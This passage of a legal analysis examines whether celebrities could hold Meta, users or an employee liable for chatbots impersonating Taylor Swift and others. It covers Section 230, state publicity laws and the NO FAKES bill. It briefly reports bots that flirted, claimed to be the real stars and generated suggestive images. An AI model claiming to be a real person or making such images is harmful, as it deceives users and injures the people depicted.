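Users are more likely to believe a bot's claim to be the real star if it has no parody label, which makes it easier for the celebrity to show injury. It matters more that a user made the bot. A fan who builds one for fun isn't selling or advertising anything, so a statutory claim against them looks weak. The common law might still apply. Goodyear argues that people who make deepfakes nearly always gain some psychological or material advantage from their choice of victim. If courts accepted this, almost all of them would meet the common law's advantage requirement.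 *Cross* would be an obstacle to a claim against Meta, because a user had created the character. Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, might be another.

Anne Hathaway was recognisable in the intimate images, and depicting her as a lingerie model probably did not transform her likeness. But the harm was mainly to her dignity, and lost licence fees are a poor measure of that. California's separate privacy claim for appropriation may suit her better than a right of publicity claim, because it covers dignitary injury, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap.

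The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 might also apply. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. However, pictures of someone in lingerie may not be explicit enough to count, and the Act does not let victims sue the platforms.

### Newer state laws

Tennessee has largely removed the difficulty over commercial advantage. Its 2024 ELVIS Act covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it. Sheffner (2026), in *From Merchandise to Movies*, calls this "a broad new cause of action". The bots' use of Swift's picture appears to fall within the Act, whether or not anyone profited. Swift has a home in Nashville, so Tennessee would be a natural place for her to sue.

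Other states' laws on digital replicas (realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance) would help these celebrities less. Montana copied the ELVIS Act in 2025 but protects only people domiciled there. Illinois's law covers recordings that substitute for work the person would otherwise have made, and a flirtatious chat is unlikely to be such a substitute. The new replica rights in California and New York protect performers who have died.

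California's governor signed SB 683 in October 2025, changing the remedy for living people. Since January 2026, section 3344 has expressly allowed plaintiffs to seek a court order while a case is under way. If the court orders removal, the defendant normally has two business days to comply. Courts could already issue such orders, according to JD Supra's *California's Updated Right of Publicity Statute Provides Increased Protection and Expedited Relief*, but the statute set no deadline. SB 683 did not change the elements of the claim, so it would have helped a celebrity get a bot taken down faster without making the bot more clearly unlawful. Opponents warned, in an analysis for the California Legislature, that judges might use the law to block protected speech before deciding a case.

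Sheffner also objects more broadly that the new replica laws cover films, satire and other storytelling, which publicity law traditionally left alone. The ELVIS Act exempts such work only as far as the First Amendment already protects it, so a satirist can't tell in advance whether their work is exempt. Sheffner is a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association, whose members make films about real people, though the article gives his own views.

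Sheffner's worry is fair, because someone who built a chatbot to mock a celebrity might have to fight a full constitutional case to defend it under the ELVIS Act. But he also accepts that protecting living performers' livelihoods could justify some limits. The Swift bots that Reuters tested contained little of the kind of commentary he wants to protect.

### What the celebrities did

Hathaway was still considering a response when the Reuters story came out, and the other celebrities had not commented. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA said high-profile artists could sue Meta under existing state law, but Horwitz did not mention any lawsuit over the bots in his story. When Sheffner wrote in 2026, he knew of no suit under the replica provisions of the five new state laws.

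The risk of having to pay Meta's legal fees may discourage a celebrity from suing. Facebook defeated Knight under a California law that lets defendants get weak claims against speech dismissed early. Goldman pointed out that Knight's side then had to pay Facebook's legal fees.

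## Whether users, the employee or Meta would be liable

If a chatbot infringed Taylor Swift's right of publicity, she would have to decide whom to sue. The person who built it is the obvious defendant, but a fan who made a chatbot for fun may be anonymous and unable to pay much. Meta can pay, but whether it could be held liable depends largely on who created the material at issue, because Section 230 protects an online service only from liability for content that someone else supplied.

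### How Section 230 works

The main provision of Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided. Meta clearly runs an online service, and a claim over making a bot available to the public treats Meta as the bot's publisher. Most of the argument would therefore be about whether another person provided the bot's words and pictures.

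Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain in a commentary for the law firm Katten. A post can have several creators, and a service loses its protection if it is one of them. Courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Offering a general tool, such as a list of suggested keywords, is not enough, even if the company knows some people misuse it.

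This protection can extend to a fake celebrity profile. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), a stranger posted a dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, with her pictures and sexually suggestive answers to the site's questionnaire. The profile led people to her home address, and she received threatening messages. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the site because the stranger had chosen the answers, even though the site had written the questions.

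Section 230 also makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", which it does not limit or expand. If a state's right of publicity is such a law, Section 230 does not protect against claims under it, even for content that came entirely from a user. The statute doesn't define intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether the term includes state publicity rights.

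### The split between appeals courts

The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that Section 230's intellectual property exception covers only federal law, such as copyright, and not state right of publicity claims. Perfect 10, a publisher of adult photographs, had sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites carrying its pictures. Because people can view online content in every state, the judges did not want one state's definition of intellectual property to determine how far a federal protection reached. Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* describes the disagreement that followed.

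The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, sued after a dating advertisement on Facebook used a photograph of her. The court held that state laws can fall within the exception and that the right of publicity does, relying partly on the Supreme Court's human cannonball case.

Trial courts in New Hampshire, Ohio and Florida have also applied the exception to state law. But a New York federal court held in 2023 that New York's statute protects people from a personal injury, so it is a privacy law and Section 230 still applies. The result can therefore depend on how a state describes its right and which appeals court has jurisdiction.

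The Third Circuit's reading fits the wording better, because the exception refers to "any" law and Congress wrote "Federal" elsewhere in the same subsection when it meant only federal law. But *CCBill* binds federal trial courts in California. Swift might prefer to sue in Tennessee, where a federal court assumed in 2011, without having to decide, that publicity claims fall within the exception.

### Two rulings on Meta's advertising tools

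If *CCBill* applies, a celebrity has to show that Meta helped create the content. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California decided two cases that bear on this, both about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's apps.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images around an advertiser's message. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his reasoning that even if the scammers supplied the idea of enormous weekly returns, the sales pitch the tool wrote around it was "still the creation of Meta". For the same reason, he found that *Carafano* did not help the company.

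The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used in advertisements with fake endorsements. They alleged that Meta had reviewed the advertisements and used its algorithms to deliver them to users, but not that its AI had generated them. *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) reports that Seeborg dismissed the case but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses, and that Meta did not become a creator of the advertisements by amplifying them.

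Baran and colleagues call the reasoning in *Bouck* unprecedented. Seeborg could have stopped at finding that Meta had contributed materially to the advertisements. Instead, he treated the company as their possible creator, which made direct liability possible. Under some laws, direct liability doesn't require the plaintiff to prove that the defendant knew about the wrong.

*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind other judges. On 11 June he dismissed the case because a 1998 federal statute bars many state-law suits over false statements connected with buying shares. The investors had argued that Meta created the advertisements, which made their case one about Meta's own false statements. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July. Securities law would not bar a publicity claim, so a celebrity could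 still use Seeborg's March reasoning. But the June dismissal makes it less likely that an appeals court will review that reasoning in *Bouck*.

### The employee's bots

Section 230 would probably not protect Meta from a claim over the Swift and Lewis Hamilton bots that its employee made, because it covers only content provided by someone else. A company acts through its staff, so if making the bots was part of the employee's job, they were Meta's own content.

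Under American law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if no manager ordered them. California courts interpret that scope broadly. They ask whether the act was incidental to the employee's duties or a foreseeable result of the employer's business. An employer is usually not liable when an employee acts for purely personal reasons and the job merely provides the opportunity.

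Stone described the bots as product testing, which would be well within the job of someone who led generative AI product work. Meta could argue in court that the bots were a hobby, or that the employee had ignored company rules. But a plaintiff would quote Stone's explanation, and breaking an employer's rule does not by itself put an act outside the scope of employment.

A court might still find that the employee built the bots privately, in which case they would have the same legal status as any other user's bots.

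The employee could be personally liable too, since working for someone else is not a defence to one's own wrongdoing. Celebrities would have little reason to sue the employee instead of Meta. California law generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs.

### A user's bot that runs on Meta's model

The outcome is much less certain for a user-built bot. The builder chose the star and wrote some instructions, but Meta's model generated the replies and the pictures people requested. Section 230 does not protect the builder from liability for what they contributed, though a claim against a fan who made no money would be difficult for other reasons.

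Meta would rely on *Suddeth*. A publicity claim is about the use of someone's identity, and the chatbot's builder chose to use Swift's. The model would have written dialogue for a vampire in the same way, so Meta could call it a neutral tool. Baran and colleagues think this reasoning should protect generative AI in general, because its output depends on what people ask for and it works the same way whatever their purpose.

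Swift would rely on *Bouck*. On one reading of the case, suggested on Eric Goldman's blog, Section 230 would cover little that a generative model produces, apart from material it repeats word for word. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is new. For example, a builder who asks for a flirtatious Taylor Swift doesn't write the chatbot's invitation to her tour bus. Much of the impersonation also happens in the replies, so they contribute to what Swift would be suing over.

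Swift has a stronger argument than Meta about the replies and generated pictures, but a weaker one about the name on the profile. Reuters's tests suggest that Meta's system contributed to the chatbots' flirting and claims to be real, whereas the dating site in *Carafano* only displayed answers that a user had selected or written.

Even if Swift got past Section 230, she would still have to prove the publicity claim, and California's statute requires a knowing use. Meta might respond that nobody at the company knew about a particular bot because software had reviewed it. Seeborg rejected a similar argument about advertisements in *Bouck*, reasoning that Meta had chosen automated review and could not then plead ignorance. The post on Goldman's blog criticises him for giving too little attention to when a machine can be said to know something. Knowledge would matter less under California's common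 law, which doesn't require it.

Meta's rule against direct impersonation probably gives celebrities no separate claim. The investors in *Bouck* argued that Meta had broken its own terms by allowing scams. Seeborg found that the terms imposed duties on users and contained no firm promise by Meta to enforce them.

### A picture that a user uploads

Meta's position is strongest when a builder uploads an existing photograph of Swift as the profile picture, because Meta created none of it. In a federal court in California, Section 230 would probably defeat a publicity claim, and *Suddeth* suggests that Meta would not lose this protection by recommending the character to other users. Under *Hepp*, the claim could continue, but Swift would still need to show that Meta itself had used her likeness.

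A single bot can combine an uploaded photograph with generated replies, so Meta might be protected from liability for one but not the other. The intimate pictures of Anne Hathaway are more like the replies, because Meta's tools generated them.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Victims can use the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act without showing who created an image, but it probably does not cover most of the pictures Reuters described. Its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" comes from a 2022 federal law and covers sexually explicit conduct, certain images involving sexual fluids, and nudity, which means uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered adult female nipple.

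A picture of an actress in lingerie that covers those parts does not meet the nudity test, however suggestive it is. A bathtub picture would meet it only if those parts were visible. A prosecutor could argue that a particular pose amounted to sexually explicit conduct, but wearing lingerie alone does not.

Even for pictures that qualify, the duty to remove them within 48 hours was not yet in force when Reuters ran its tests, because Congress had given platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for handling removal requests.

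### What the NO FAKES bill would cover

A second federal measure, the NO FAKES bill (S. 4591), would also cover non-sexual pictures. The committee's version, in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual a property right to authorise the use of digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A celebrity would not have to prove commercial use. The bill would also count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so the conflict between *CCBill* and *Hepp* would not affect claims under it.

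The bill would only partly cover a text chatbot with a celebrity's picture. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness and is in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. Written dialogue is neither a voice nor a visual likeness, so a bot could call itself Taylor Swift and invite people to Nashville without its words counting as a replica.

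A photorealistic generated profile picture would count, but a cartoon or an ordinary, unaltered photograph would not. Meta could therefore replace a realistic picture with a drawing and leave the character running.

It is less clear whether the bill covers pictures that bots send in chats. The bill covers making a replica available to the public, and a picture sent to one user in a private chat may not be public. The Hathaway images were public because a user had shared them.

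The bill also covers products designed mainly to produce replicas of a specific person without permission. AI Studio is a general tool, so it would fall outside this provision. A Swift character that generates pictures of her on request comes closer to being covered, but Meta could argue that people used it mainly to chat.

Platforms that mainly carry users' uploads, as Instagram and Facebook do, would have several duties:

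- They would have to register an agent to receive complaints.
- After a valid notice, they would have to remove the replica as soon as "technologically and practically feasible".
- They would have to remove later uploads that match its digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file.
- They would have to tell both the person depicted and the uploader about the removal. If the uploader contested it, the platform could restore the material after 14 days unless the person depicted had sued.

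The bill imposes no general duty to monitor. Digital fingerprints would do little to catch chatbot images, because a bot can generate a new picture each time someone asks.

A platform that broke the law despite a good-faith effort to comply would owe at least $25,000 per work. If it made no such effort, the statutory amount could reach $750,000 per work. Individuals would owe at least $5,000.

Under the bill, a platform of this kind is liable only after it has received a notice or court order, or has deliberately avoided one. There is no exception for material created by the platform's own staff. If the bill is read literally, Meta could have avoided liability for the employee's Swift pictures by removing them on request. The employee, who presumably knew that Swift had not consented, could have been personally liable from the start.

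The exemptions cover news, documentary and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. The main ones don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. Satire and parody must be "bona fide", and a disclaimer is not a defence. Meta's parody label would therefore not excuse a realistic picture unless the use really was a parody.

None of this would help the celebrities with the 2025 bots, because the bill applies only to conduct after its enactment.

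### Support for the bill and Cruz's objection

Senators have worked on the NO FAKES Act since a 2023 draft, and the 2026 version was its fourth appearance, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. OpenAI, Disney, the Motion Picture Association, major record companies and SAG-AFTRA supported an earlier Senate version, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026).

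The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). Three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, nevertheless raised First Amendment concerns at the meeting, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's lead sponsors, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz did. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's report, says he worried that the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

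Cruz said he was willing to keep working with Blackburn. His objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still pass the bill by an ordinary vote. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The exemption for satire answers part of Cruz's objection, since a satirist could rely on it in court, but many disputes would never reach court. To contest a removal, an uploader would have to provide a notarised signature, make a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to a federal court's jurisdiction. Someone who had made a joke video might well give up. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) opposes the bill in *Tell Congress* as another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms. The bill's penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false notices should discourage the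 worst abuses, but it would do less to prevent mistaken complaints made in good faith.

### Goodyear's proposal for notice and takedown

Michael Goodyear, a law professor at New York Law School, thinks courts could create a takedown system without waiting for Congress. They would first accept that the right of publicity is intellectual property, as the Third Circuit did in *Hepp*, which would remove platforms' Section 230 protection from these claims. They would then borrow a rule from trademark law.

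That rule comes from *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a case about allegedly counterfeit jewellery. A federal appeals court held that eBay would be liable for its sellers' infringements only if it knew about specific listings, not just that counterfeits were on the site, and failed to remove them. Goodyear argues that a similar rule for likenesses would push platforms to remove deepfakes once someone reported them. He also wants courts to return to the right's original concern with dignity, so that it covers sexualised images that nobody is selling.

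The proposal would immediately help with user-made celebrity bots, because Swift's representatives could report a character and Meta would risk liability if it left the character up. Her representatives would still have to find each one. NBC's discovery of "Taylor Swif" in early 2025 would have obliged Meta to deal with that bot, but not to look for others.

The main objection is that platforms would remove lawful speech. A company may have to pay damages if it wrongly keeps a bot online but loses almost nothing if it wrongly deletes a satirical one. Goodyear replies that publicity law already includes free-speech limits and that courts could weigh the degree of harm and the maker's intent. He considers this an advantage over the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal requirement has no First Amendment exceptions. But Meta's reviewers would decide before any judge did, and they would have a strong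 incentive to delete.

The trademark rule also lacks a formal procedure for contesting removals, so a satirist could have even less recourse than under the NO FAKES bill. Courts that adopt Goodyear's approach should add one. But federal courts in California could not adopt that approach for state publicity claims unless the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court first rejected *CCBill*.
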